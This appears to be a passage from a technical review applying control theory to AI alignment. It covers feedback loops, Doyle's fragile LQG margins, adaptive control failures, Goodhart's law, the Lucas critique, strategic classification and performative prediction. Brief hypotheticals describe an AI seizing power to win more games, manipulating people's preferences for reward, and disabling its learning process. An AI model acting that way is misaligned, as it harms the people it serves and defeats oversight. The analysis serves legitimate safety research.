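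The controller chooses updates that minimise a total cost, which rises with the square of the gap between score and target and with the square of each update. Take a single weight with $c = 1$ and no noise, and let the total cost count squared updates twice as heavily as squared gaps. The best policy then closes half the remaining gap at each step. If the toxicity score starts at 0.30 and the target is 0.10, the score goes to 0.20, then 0.15, then 0.125. When noise hides the weights, a Kalman filter estimates them. It predicts the next score and shifts its estimate in proportion to the prediction error. For linear systems with normally distributed noise and squared costs, engineers can design the best estimator and the best controller separately, and the combination is still optimal.

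With many weights, though, a single score measures change in only one direction, the one that $c$ picks out. Noise also moves the weights in other directions, without affecting the score. This does no harm if people care only about the score, but if the goal also depends on directions that $c$ ignores, the loop can hold the score near its target while the goal drifts. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender, optimisation pushed the neglected attributes down, whereas here noise makes them wander.

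The control loop is the only feedback path in the example, so the model's outputs can't alter $c$, $v_t$ or $y^*$. Suppose training replaced crude insults with subtle ones, and raters who read thousands of them became slower to notice them. The relationship between weights and score would change, and the equations have no term for that change.

Perrier considers the objection from Goodhart's law that formal control needs a precise objective, and that precise versions of human values invite gaming. Perrier replies that every optimisation method faces this problem and that control theory has tools for it. Minimax optimisation picks the action with the least bad worst case. Robust model predictive control plans a few steps ahead against a bounded range of disturbances, acts, then replans. Game theory treats the system that games the objective as an opponent.

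The fact that other methods share the problem doesn't make formal control any safer. Its tools are a better answer, provided that someone can bound in advance how wrong the objective might be. Karwowski and colleagues' minimax stopping rule depends on such a bound. The linear example has none, because it treats $c$ and $y^*$ as known.

Perrier's wider scheme divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, from hardware up to public policy, and problems found in the upper layers lead to corrections lower down. A second model couples two AI systems, so each one's state and costs depend on what the other does. Perrier names interactions between AI agents and their human overseers as a subject for future research.

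### A target that the machine has to learn

Shah worried that people don't fully know their destination. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) deals with an easier case, in which the person knows it and the machine doesn't. It defines the problem as a game between a human and a robot. At the start, a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants is drawn at random, and only the human sees it. Both players then act and watch each other, and both earn the same reward, which depends on $\theta$. The robot has to infer $\theta$ from what the human does, which gives the human a reason to teach it.

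Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that expects people to do what is best in isolation would take two staples as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot navigating a grid, using 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after demonstrations that earned the most reward.

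This game includes a feedback path that Perrier's linear example lacks, because the human changes their behaviour in response to how the robot learns. The robot has no reward channel to tamper with, since its payoff is the human's true reward rather than a reported score. The definition describes the reward parameters, $\theta$, as "static", and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute misalignment in AI entirely to the person knowing something the machine doesn't. With $\theta$ fixed, this makes alignment a problem of estimating $\theta$, which should get easier with more evidence. The problem would be different if the robot could influence $\theta$, as it can in later models of changing preferences, because making people easier to please might then yield more reward than finding out what they want.

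The best solution also assumes that the human and the robot can agree on a joint strategy beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this clearly infeasible in reality and leave the coordination problem to future work.

### Setting goals as well as reaching them

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, count the choice of goals as part of control. In their definition, a person or organisation is in control if it can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, first, that people can set goals and replace the ones that fail. Second, they need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Third, the loop must have requisite variety, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's term for a range of responses wide enough to match the disturbances it meets. A heater that copes with mild weather but not a blizzard lacks requisite variety,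 as does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Fourth, the goals of the parts must serve the goal of the whole.

A delivery company illustrates the last requirement. It pays drivers a bonus for delivering every parcel and counts a delivery when the driver scans the barcode at the address, so a driver can scan the parcels and keep them. Stricter rules might prevent this, but they would also leave honest drivers with fewer ways to deal with a closed road. Chin and colleagues regard this tension between alignment and variety as general.

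They also name more feedback paths than Shah, Millidge or Perrier. A decision can fail because it ignores how the surroundings will react, and an intervention can become the next disturbance. Recommender systems filter what people learn about the world. AI can also change the target, for example when a stream of extreme content leads someone to replace their goals. Or it can keep the target fixed, because an organisation that has spent heavily on a system built around one goal may be reluctant to adopt another. The dishonest driver can influence the reward channel because he produces the reading that earns his bonus.

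This breadth makes the model less precise. Chin and colleagues write control as a function that takes a goal and a system and returns yes or no. This helps work out why an organisation failed, but the function contains no loop gain or speed of response, so it can't predict whether the effect of a given path will die out or grow.

According to a theorem by Conant and Ashby, a good controller needs a model of whatever it controls. This is compatible with Millidge's claim that crude models are enough. In the one-line model, a controller with $k = 1$ works whatever the value of $a$, as long as it stays between 0 and 2. A crude model is enough if it includes everything that could push $a$ out of that range, and an omitted feedback path could do so.

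### Models that add a path

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, write the path through people into their equations:

$$z^{H}_{t+1} = f^{H}\big(z^{H}_t,\ a^{AI}_t,\ a^{H}_t,\ o^{H}_t\big).$$

A person's beliefs and intentions at the next step, $z^{H}_{t+1}$, depend on their present state, the AI's action, their own action and what they observe. In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help with heating food. The suggestion to use a bowl is harmless, but the child may then put a metal bowl in the microwave. A safety filter would predict that response and change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

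Bajcsy and Fisac treat people's values as the quantity to optimise and their critical needs as constraints that must hold at all times, whatever people might conceivably do. In robotics, engineers who sought such guarantees by planning for the worst human behaviour often built machines that were too cautious even in ordinary situations.

*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) adds a path through competition between AI agents. Let $\bar k$ be the average goal of a fleet of agents, weighted by the resources each one holds, and let $k^*$ be the target. Then

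$$\dot{\bar k} = -\gamma(\bar k - k^*) + Vg ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of control, $V$ measures how much the agents' goals differ, and $g$ is how strongly the environment rewards departures from the target. The average goal settles at a distance of $\lVert Vg\rVert/\gamma$ from the target. With $V = 0.2$, $g = 3$ and $\gamma = 2$, that distance is 0.3. Doubling the control halves it, but only infinite control would remove it, whereas removing the reward for departures closes the gap completely. The result depends on a steady supply of new variation. Control also pulls the agents' goals towards one another, so without newcomers $V$ would shrink to zero and the gap would close by itself.

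The table compares the models on the four feedback paths. "Included" means the equations or the proposed loop contain the path. "Named" means the author raises it as a problem or a possibility without modelling it.

| Model | People and data measured | Target | Reward channel | Next model or its training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | changes in values enter as outside disturbances | named: manipulation | named: disabling the learning process | included: fresh human data updates the estimate |
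| Millidge | absent | constant | named: a system that works against its controller | included: each system helps to build the next |
| Perrier, linear example | absent | constant | absent | absent |
| Perrier, two-system model | included for the other AI system; human overseers named | set by designers | named: gaming the objective | absent |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | included: the human adapts to the robot | constant | absent | included: the human chooses what to show the robot |
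| Chin and colleagues | named: surroundings react to interventions | named: AI can shift or freeze goals | named: the driver's barcode scans | only as part of the general loop |
| Bajcsy and Fisac | included: beliefs and intentions change | critical needs act as constraints | absent | included: interaction affects what the AI learns |
| *A Mathematical Theory of Value* | absent | constant | absent | included as selection among agents |

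## What sensor error, delay and a moving target do to a controller

How much an omitted path matters depends on how it would affect the loop. Some faults slow a controller down or make it swing wildly, while others leave it short of the target even though the measured error is zero.

### A toy loop with four faults

The following loop is an illustration, not a model of any real AI system. Let $x$ be the state people care about, $r$ the target and $y$ the measurement of $x$. At each step the controller adds a correction in proportion to the measured gap:

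$$x_{t+1} = x_t + k\,(r_t - y_t).$$

The number $k$ is the gain. Suppose $x$ starts 10 below the target. With an exact sensor and a fixed target, each step multiplies the gap by $1-k$, as in the one-line model of self-improvement with $a = 1$. The corrections accumulate, so the gap shrinks to zero, whereas the cruise control always stayed slightly below its set speed.

If the sensor reads too high by a constant amount $b$, corrections stop when $y$ equals $r$, which leaves $x$ at $r - b$. The gain $k$ does not affect this error. If $b$ is 2, $x$ ends 2 below the target whether $k$ is 0.1 or 1.5. This is the simplest version of the thermostat on the oven wall. The fault is easy to repair, because one independent measurement of $x$ is enough to find $b$, and raising the target by the same amount cancels it.

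Delay causes a different kind of trouble. With an exact, immediate sensor the loop is stable for any $k$ between 0 and 2. Above 1 it overshoots, but each overshoot is smaller than the last. If every measurement arrives one step late, the gap $e$ follows

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k\,e_{t-1},$$

and the upper limit on $k$ drops from 2 to 1. The behaviour depends on the roots of $z^2 - z + k = 0$. Their product is $k$, and for any $k$ above 0.25 they are a complex pair of size $\sqrt{k}$, so the swings grow once $k$ passes 1. With a gain of 1.2 and no delay, the gap goes from 10 to −2 to 0.4. With one step of delay it goes 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, and the swings keep growing. Two steps of delay lower the limit to about 0.62, and ten steps lower it to 0.15. The pauses for testing that Millidge proposes would remove this kind of delay. At least the fault is easy to see, since the readings themselves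 swing.

The remaining two faults don't show in the readings. Suppose a share $s$ of each correction raises only the reading, as when a course spends 30% of its time on exam technique that teaches nothing else. The reading rises by the full correction, but $x$ rises by only $1-s$ of it. Corrections stop when the reading has risen by 10 and $x$ by $10(1-s)$. With $s = 0.3$, a real gap of 3 remains when the measured error reaches zero. As before, the gain doesn't affect the size of this gap.

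Unlike a constant bias, this error grows with the total amount of correction. A starting gap of 100 would leave an error of 30. Worse, a loop that has to keep correcting keeps adding to the error. If an outside disturbance lowers $x$ by 1 at every step and $k$ is 0.5, the reading settles 2 below the target, where each correction is 1 and cancels the disturbance in the reading. But only 0.7 of each correction reaches $x$, so $x$ falls by 0.3 a step. After 100 steps at this level, $x$ has fallen by 30 and the reading hasn't changed.

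Finally, suppose the sensor is exact but the target moves towards the output $x$ by a fraction $g$ of the gap at each step. Each step now multiplies the gap by $1-k-g$, and $x$ covers $k/(k+g)$ of the original distance before it meets the target. With $k = 0.4$, $g = 0.1$ and an initial gap of 10, $x$ rises by 4 on the first step while the target drops by 1. In the end $x$ has risen by 8 and the target has dropped by 2, so the error measured against the current target is zero.

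A higher gain does help here. At $k = 0.9$ only 1 of the 10 is left uncovered, because the output arrives before the target has moved far. Any delay, though, limits how high the gain can go. Whether the uncovered part is a loss depends on the goal, and the equations are the same either way. People who lower a target because they have learned something may have lost nothing, but people who lower it because they have got used to poor results have lost 2.

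### Optimal controllers with no margin for error

Unmodelled dynamics are responses of a real system that the designer's equations leave out, such as the flexing of an aircraft's wing. Control engineers usually protect against them with a stability margin, which is how far the real loop can depart from the model before it becomes unstable. In the toy loop with an exact sensor and a gain of 0.5, each correction could be almost four times as strong as the designer assumed before the swings began to grow.

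By the late 1970s engineers had proved that one kind of optimal controller has generous stability margins. If the system is linear, the costs are squared and the controller can measure the full state, the loop stays stable even when corrections are anywhere from just over half to many times their intended strength. But sensors usually give only partial and noisy readings, so the controller also needs a Kalman filter to estimate the state, as in Perrier's linear example. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this combination has no guaranteed margins.

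The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one control and one sensor. Doyle multiplied the strength of the control by a factor $m$, while the filter's equations still assumed a factor of 1. The loop can be stable only if

$$1 + (1-m)\,d f > 0, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}, \quad f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}.$$

Here $q$ is how heavily the designer penalises errors compared with control effort, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the disturbances. If both are 1, $df$ is about 17.9, and the loop becomes unstable when the control is 6% stronger than the model assumes. A further condition makes it unstable when the control is about 8% weaker. If both are 10,000, control that is 0.01% too strong is enough to make the loop unstable. The margin shrinks as the designer demands tighter control or allows for more disturbance. Doyle noted that engineers had often made both adjustments to try to make their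 designs less sensitive.

Doyle's counterexample shows that an optimal controller can be this fragile, though not how many are. He concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design. The example also suggests that a simplified model can't safely leave out a feedback path just because it is weak. A path that made each action 7% more effective would hardly change the toy loop at a gain of 0.5, but it would destabilise Doyle's controller.

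### Controllers that learn

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters using data it collects while running, so it resembles an AI system that keeps training after release more closely than a fixed controller does. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the field to the autopilots of the 1950s. High-performance aircraft flew in such varied conditions that no fixed gain worked in all of them. An early method, the MIT rule, moved each parameter in the direction that reduced the error, much as training adjusts the weights of a neural network. The method could become unstable when the adjustment lagged too far behind the measurement.

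By about 1980 several groups had proved that newer adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the system's relative degree, roughly the number of stages of lag between an action and its effect on the output. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) examined what happened when this assumption failed. The controller in the main simulation suited a system with one slow response, but the simulated system also had a pair of fast responses that died away about 15 times sooner, a detail that a designer would normally leave out.

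One test gave a controller a constant target and added a small, regular oscillation to the output. The output seemed to settle, with only a steady ripple, but one of the controller's parameters kept drifting until the loop became unstable. The parameter drifted because the controller learns by multiplying the error by another measured signal and keeping a running total of the results. The oscillation gets into both signals, and the product of two waves of the same frequency usually has a nonzero average, so the total grows for as long as the oscillation lasts.

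A smaller disturbance only postpones the failure. The time to failure varies with the inverse square of the disturbance's size, so a disturbance one-tenth as large takes 100 times as long to destabilise the loop. Even a constant disturbance eventually destabilised it.

Rohrs and colleagues also found a faster failure. When they varied the target at one particular frequency, the loop became unstable. At that frequency, the neglected responses delayed each correction by half a cycle, so the corrections pushed the output the wrong way and amplified the oscillation. The loop stayed stable when they varied the target by a slightly larger amount at half that frequency.

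They concluded that existing adaptive controllers were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. The journal version, by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), was milder and accepted such controllers where engineers could guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable. Karl Johan Åström, a pioneer of adaptive control, offered another explanation in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper. A constant target provides enough information to fix only one parameter, and this controller had two. Many pairs of values therefore fitted the data equally well, and disturbances pushed the parameters along the line of possible pairs.

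On this account, the remedy is better data. Engineers can vary the target slowly and by enough to determine both parameters, or switch the adaptation off when the data contain too little information. Åström called this the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues accepted that a richer signal could help, but warned that the controller might still tolerate only extremely small modelling errors.

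*Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) treats unmodelled dynamics as the counterpart of unseen data in machine learning. The comparison suggests caution about retraining, because in the simulations a controller could perform well on the measured output while its parameters were heading for failure. But it doesn't show that the instability results apply to language models, which use different learning rules and far richer data.

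### Designing for bounded error

Engineers don't need a perfect model to deal with these problems. In robust control, they set a bound on how wrong the model could be and look for a controller that works for every system within that bound. If the delay in the toy loop is unknown but never more than ten steps, any gain below 0.15 is stable. However, a low gain makes the correction slower. With no delay, a gain of 0.1 takes 22 steps to close 90% of the gap, while a gain of 1 closes all of it in one. Similarly, if at most 5% of any correction can change only the reading, a one-off correction leaves at most 5% of the original gap.

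Adaptive control now has guarantees of this kind. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) adds a projection step that stops each parameter at a preset limit so it can't drift indefinitely. The paper proves that the system then stays bounded for a certain class of unmodelled dynamics, calculates how wide that class is, and demonstrates the result on the example Rohrs and colleagues used. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such changes to regularisation in machine learning. Lambert recommends the same kind of restraint for training on human ratings.

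According to an MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, the theory dates from the early 1980s, but finding margins that engineers could calculate and use remained an open problem long afterwards. The thesis offers a solution for linear systems whose full state the controller can measure. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) also makes a limited claim for robust adaptation, that it enlarges the set of situations a controller can handle.

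This approach depends entirely on the bound, as does Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule. An engineer can measure how a wing flexes by shaking it on a test rig, but a bound on how far a chatbot shifts its raters' standards would have to come from experiments on raters. That bound might not hold for the next, more persuasive model.

### Does every control system Goodhart?

Gordon Seidoh Worley, who writes about AI alignment, is much more pessimistic and claims that "Goodharting is just a fact of any control system." Worley argues that every real sensor has some error, which affects the outcome because the controller acts on the sensor's readings, and that under enough optimisation pressure the error comes to dominate. Worley calls the argument a bit handwavy and asks whether someone could prove it.

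One reader replied with the example of a government that wants fewer mosquitoes but has only rough counts for each county. It will spend too much in some counties and too little in others, but the number of mosquitoes will still go down. Running the programme for longer doesn't make the counting errors dominate the outcome.

The toy loop supports this reply. Suppose the sensor error can vary in any way, provided it never exceeds some size $E$. For gains up to 1, the next gap is at most $(1-k)$ times the current gap plus $kE$. Any gap larger than $E$ therefore tends to shrink, and $x$ eventually settles within about $E$ of the target and stays there however long the loop runs. For gains between 1 and 2, the long-run limit on the gap is $kE/(2-k)$, which is three times $E$ at a gain of 1.5. If the errors are random and independent from one step to the next, a low gain averages most of them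 away. At a gain of 0.1, the variance of $x$ is about 5% of the sensor error's variance.

A similar bound holds for a system that maximises a score instead of aiming for a set point. If every option's score is within $E$ of its true worth, the highest-scoring option is worth at most $2E$ less than the best option. This bound does not apply to the heavy-tailed errors that made selection useless or harmful in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's models, because those errors have no maximum size.

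But bounded sensor error does not guarantee bounded harm in every control system. In *On hybrid controllers that induce input-to-state stability with respect to measurement noise*, Sanfelice and Teel discuss a nonlinear system built by Randy Freeman. With an exact sensor, a smooth controller that responds only to the current measurement can bring this system to rest from any starting point. Yet for every controller of that type, arbitrarily small sensor errors can send the state to infinity in a finite time.

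A weaker guarantee still holds if the system and the controller are both continuous. For any limited range of starting points, the state stays bounded if the noise is low enough. Sanfelice and Teel also found a controller that restores nearly the full guarantee for Freeman's system. It stores an earlier measurement and reverses the direction of its push when the current measurement reaches twice that size. Its designers don't need to know in advance how large the noise will be. The failure therefore came from the type of controller, and engineers could fix it without a better sensor.

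Worley answered the mosquito example differently. The reader had granted that extreme pressure might lead officials to bribe the surveyors, and Worley replied that bribery counts as error too, because the term covers every source of error, not just faulty equipment. When another reader asked where the error was in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, Worley pointed to things its designers might have forgotten to specify. A more capable version might seize power to win more games. In that case the program would measure its wins perfectly, and the error would be the difference between winning at Go and everything else people want.

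This wider definition protects the claim from the mosquito example, but it also removes the argument for the claim. All sensors are imperfect, but it doesn't follow that all sensors can be corrupted. Noise in an honest count shrinks as the counting method improves, whereas a bribed surveyor can report any number, however good the method is. We need a further premise to conclude that error will dominate because measurement is imperfect. One that works is that the controller's own actions can enlarge the error, as in the toy loop where part of each correction goes into the reading. With a steady disturbance, the error in that loop grows without limit. Another such premise is that the system can reach states where the measurement was never reliable.

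So the claim is false of control systems in general, but true of some with a particular feedback path or a large enough range of action. These objections don't undermine Worley's narrower, practical question of whether people can keep the error small enough to be happy with the result, by improving measurement or reducing optimisation pressure.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

Although omitted paths can do this much damage, the good regulator theorem, which says that a good controller needs a model, does not show that the model must be complete. The proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) establishes much less than the title claims.

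In the theorem, a system produces events $S$ with fixed probabilities, a regulator responds with $R$, and the outcome $Z$ depends on both. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of $Z$, making outcomes as predictable as possible. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given event in the same way, so $R$ is a function of $S$.

To see why, suppose that on cold nights a regulator sometimes heats a room to 20°C and sometimes leaves it at 12°C. If 20°C is more common than 12°C overall, heating the room every cold night would make the outcomes more predictable, so the original regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to an event only if all the responses it uses lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one of those responses doesn't change the outcomes, and it makes the response a function of the event.

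Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system, though it need not resemble a model in the ordinary sense. A regulator that gives the same response to every event qualifies if that response works, even though it carries no information about the system. The theorem also allows equally successful regulators that are not models, which Conant and Ashby describe as unnecessarily complex. Its only measure of success is how predictable the outcome is, so a thermostat that reliably heats a bedroom to 45°C would count as a good regulator. The theorem therefore can't be used to determine whether a controller serves the goal or a proxy.

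The assumption that the probabilities of $S$ are fixed matters most for feedback. The proof holds them constant while comparing ways of responding, so the regulator's choices never affect the events it will face. Conant and Ashby allow the probabilities to change slowly, in which case the best regulator has to change with them, but they don't analyse a regulator that causes the change.

A good reason to want a model is that knowing how disturbances lead to errors lets a controller act early. A controller that only reacts to errors must wait for one to occur. For example, a cow's brain can respond to a fall in blood temperature by producing more heat. But when someone drives ice-cold air past the cow, its temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold.

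Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement that covers every good regulator in their setting, where time moves in steps and nothing is random. They start with a set of acceptable joint states of the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty part of that set is closed, meaning that once the agent and environment enter it, they never leave. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in the closed set. The paper proves that these beliefs always update consistently as the agent acts and receives new readings.

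The beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the agent, and they may be trivial. A doorstop is a good regulator, yet it has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change as she eliminates suspects one by one. Conant and Ashby concluded that designers must build a model, but Virgo and colleagues do not draw that conclusion from their own theorem.

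A controller can therefore do its job with a crude model or none, as the toy loop does with one line of arithmetic. But to show that a set of states is closed, the people who vouch for the controller must calculate what the real system will do, including any effect of the controller on its own sensor. In the toy loop with a steady disturbance of 1 and a gain of 0.5, designers who assume that all of each correction goes into $x$ will calculate that $x$ settles 2 below the target. If 30% of each correction goes into the reading instead, $x$ falls below that level and keeps falling, even with the same controller.

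## When the people and data being measured respond

In the toy loop, a share of each correction, fixed in advance, went into the reading. When the readings come from people, that share depends on how they respond, and they have reasons to respond once a measurement affects them. Economists encountered this problem in the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers have since worked out when a model that is repeatedly retrained on the results of its own predictions will stabilize.

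### The Lucas critique

An econometric model of that period was a set of equations whose coefficients economists had estimated from past data. To compare two tax policies, they put each one into the equations and compared the results. Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the coefficients summarise the decisions of firms and households, who plan around the policy they expect. A new policy changes the plans, and with them the coefficients. Lucas wrote the corrected model as

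$$y_{t+1} = F\big(y_t,\ x_t,\ \theta(\lambda),\ \varepsilon_t\big).$$

The next state of the economy, $y_{t+1}$, depends on its current state, the policy variables $x_t$ and random shocks $\varepsilon_t$. The coefficients $\theta$ depend on $\lambda$, the government's rule for setting policy, whereas standard practice treated them as constant.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for buying machinery. The best estimates of the time assumed that firms took any change in the credit to be permanent. But governments use such credits to fight recessions, so a firm that expects the credit to end will bring its purchases forward. Lucas assumed a cost of capital of 14%, depreciation of 15% a year, and a credit that is typically on for one year and off for five. Under these assumptions, switching the credit on raises the capital firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit calculation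 implies.

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, because forecasters kept adjusting the coefficients to recent errors. But that success gave no evidence about what would happen under a different policy. Similarly, a company that retrains a recommender every week may predict its users' behavior closely without knowing how they would respond to a different recommender. But Lucas's examples are calculations rather than measurements, and econometricians have since disputed how many real forecasting failures occurred because people changed their behavior in response to a new policy.

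### Changing features to suit a rule

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. *Strategic Classification* (2015) points out that parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books. It models this as a game in which the institution first chooses a rule, and each applicant then decides how far to change their features, weighing the cost against the benefit of acceptance.

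Suppose the school admits children from homes with at least 100 books, admission is worth £500 to a family, and books cost £2 each. A family will buy up to 250 books to get in, so every family qualifies and the rule no longer distinguishes between them. If the school raises the requirement to 350, only families who already owned at least 100 books will find it worth buying enough to qualify. The school again admits the children it wanted, but a family that started with 100 books has to buy 250 more.

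The books leave the child's abilities unchanged, but some responses to a rule are real improvements. A student who studies for an exam may learn the subject. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) models this case by letting the outcome change along with people's features. The relationship between features and outcomes stays the same, so the measure still predicts the outcome. A feedback path through the people being measured can therefore help the goal, depending on what they have to do to raise their scores.

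*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment that measured such a response in Kenya, where some lenders set credit limits based on how people use their phones. The researchers built an app that imitated these lenders' products and recruited 1,557 people to run it. In some weeks they paid people to change a single behaviour, such as the number of texts they sent, to measure how hard each behaviour was to fake. In other weeks the app paid up to 1,000 shillings if it classified the user as, for example, a high earner. Some participants also saw the payment formula. One formula paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent and 1 for every ten evening texts, plus 5 for every ten calls made.

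Disclosing the formula reduced the predictive performance of standard rules by 23% on average. Björkegren and colleagues also designed rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour is to fake, and estimated that disclosure reduced the performance of those rules by only about 8%. The size of the effect depended on what the rule predicted. According to the appendix to the study's newer version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), disclosure should raise the error of the standard income rule from \$3.57 to \$3.88 but barely change that of the adjusted rule. For a rule that predicted intelligence, disclosure made almost no difference to either version. The experiment is better evidence that people respond than of how much real lenders lose, because phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income to begin with.

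Lucas concluded that policymakers must tell citizens the rule if they want to predict how citizens will respond. The Kenyan results show that disclosing a rule encourages people to game it, but that a designer who has measured how hard each kind of gaming is can predict most of it.

Suppose a rule adds $w$ to a person's score for each unit of some behaviour, and faking $m$ units takes effort $cm^2/2$. The person does best by maximizing $wm - cm^2/2$, which gives $m = w/c$ and inflates the score by $w^2/c$. With $w = 2$ and $c = 4$, the score rises by 1. Halving the weight cuts the inflation to a quarter, while honest differences between people still count for half as much as before.

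Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, show that in this model the bias is proportional to the sum of the squared weights when the cost of changing a feature is quadratic. Ridge regression, a standard method for stopping a model from fitting noise, penalises exactly that sum, so it also protects against manipulation. It is the wrong correction, though, if the cost depends on the percentage by which people change a feature. When the costs are known, Hennessy and Goodhart recommend evaluating each candidate rule on the behaviour it would produce.

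Gaming the rule does lasting damage when some people are better at it than others, because a high score may then reflect either the trait being measured or skill at faking it. If everyone inflated their scores equally, the designer could subtract the excess.

### Predictions that change their own target

People can respond to a prediction without trying to game it. For example, when a navigation app recommends a clear road, drivers fill it. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that such effects are not just Goodhart's law.

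In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that published economic forecasts must defeat themselves in this way. Three economists answered him in the 1950s, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. Suppose 80% of drivers would take the main road if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in the published forecast deters half a percentage point of drivers. If the forecast were 80%, only 40% would take the road, but a forecast of 53.3% would come true. Such a forecast always exists if the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in behaviour.

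Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, extended the idea to machine learning. Ordinary theory assumes that a model's data come from one fixed distribution. In performative prediction, deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ produces a distribution $D(\theta)$, which may differ for every model. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss, or error, on a case $z$, there are two ways for a model to be best:

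$$\theta_{S} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{S})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{O} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The stable model $\theta_S$ has the lowest loss of any model on the data that $\theta_S$ produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The optimal model $\theta_O$ has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that it would produce.

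Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, a coin of one type lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is a 50% chance of heads. Each percentage point the forecast rises above 50% raises the chance of heads by a quarter of a point. Coins of the opposite type behave the same way with tails. The table gives the average squared error of three forecasts on the data each one produces.

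| Model | Forecast of heads | Actual frequency of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained before any deployment | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model is wrong about the coin by ten points but has the lowest error because its exaggeration makes the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. In a test on the existing data, which the first model produced, the optimal model would look worse than the model it should replace, with an error of 0.21.

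How a company chooses its models therefore matters. Retraining fits the model to the latest data without accounting for the model's effect on them, so it moves towards the stable model and does not reward steering. But if the company deploys several versions and keeps whichever scores best afterwards, it selects for steering, even if nobody intended that. This is harmless in the coin example, but it would not be if a recommender scored well by making its users more predictable.

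Stability is also easier to check. Developers can gather data under the current model, train a new one and see whether it does better on that data. To confirm that a model is optimal, they would have to know how every other model would change the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data gathered under a stable model give no reason to change it, even when a better model exists.

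### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues also found a condition under which repeated retraining reaches a stable model. It involves three numbers:

- **Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$.** Changing the model's parameters by one unit moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$. The measure is the earth mover's distance, roughly how far one would have to shift the data points, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.
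- **Smoothness, $\beta$.** Moving the data by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta$.
- **Curvature, $\gamma$.** The loss curves upwards around its lowest point at least as steeply as a bowl with curvature $\gamma$.

Now change the deployed model by one unit. The data move by at most $\varepsilon$, which tilts the loss by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. In a bowl with curvature $\gamma$, a tilt of that size shifts the lowest point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. That ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain of retraining. If it is below 1, or equivalently if

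$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

each round brings the model closer to a single stable point. With a ratio of 0.5, the distance at least halves every time. The stable and optimal models also lie close together when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\gamma$. Weak feedback is then a modest nuisance that regular retraining takes care of.

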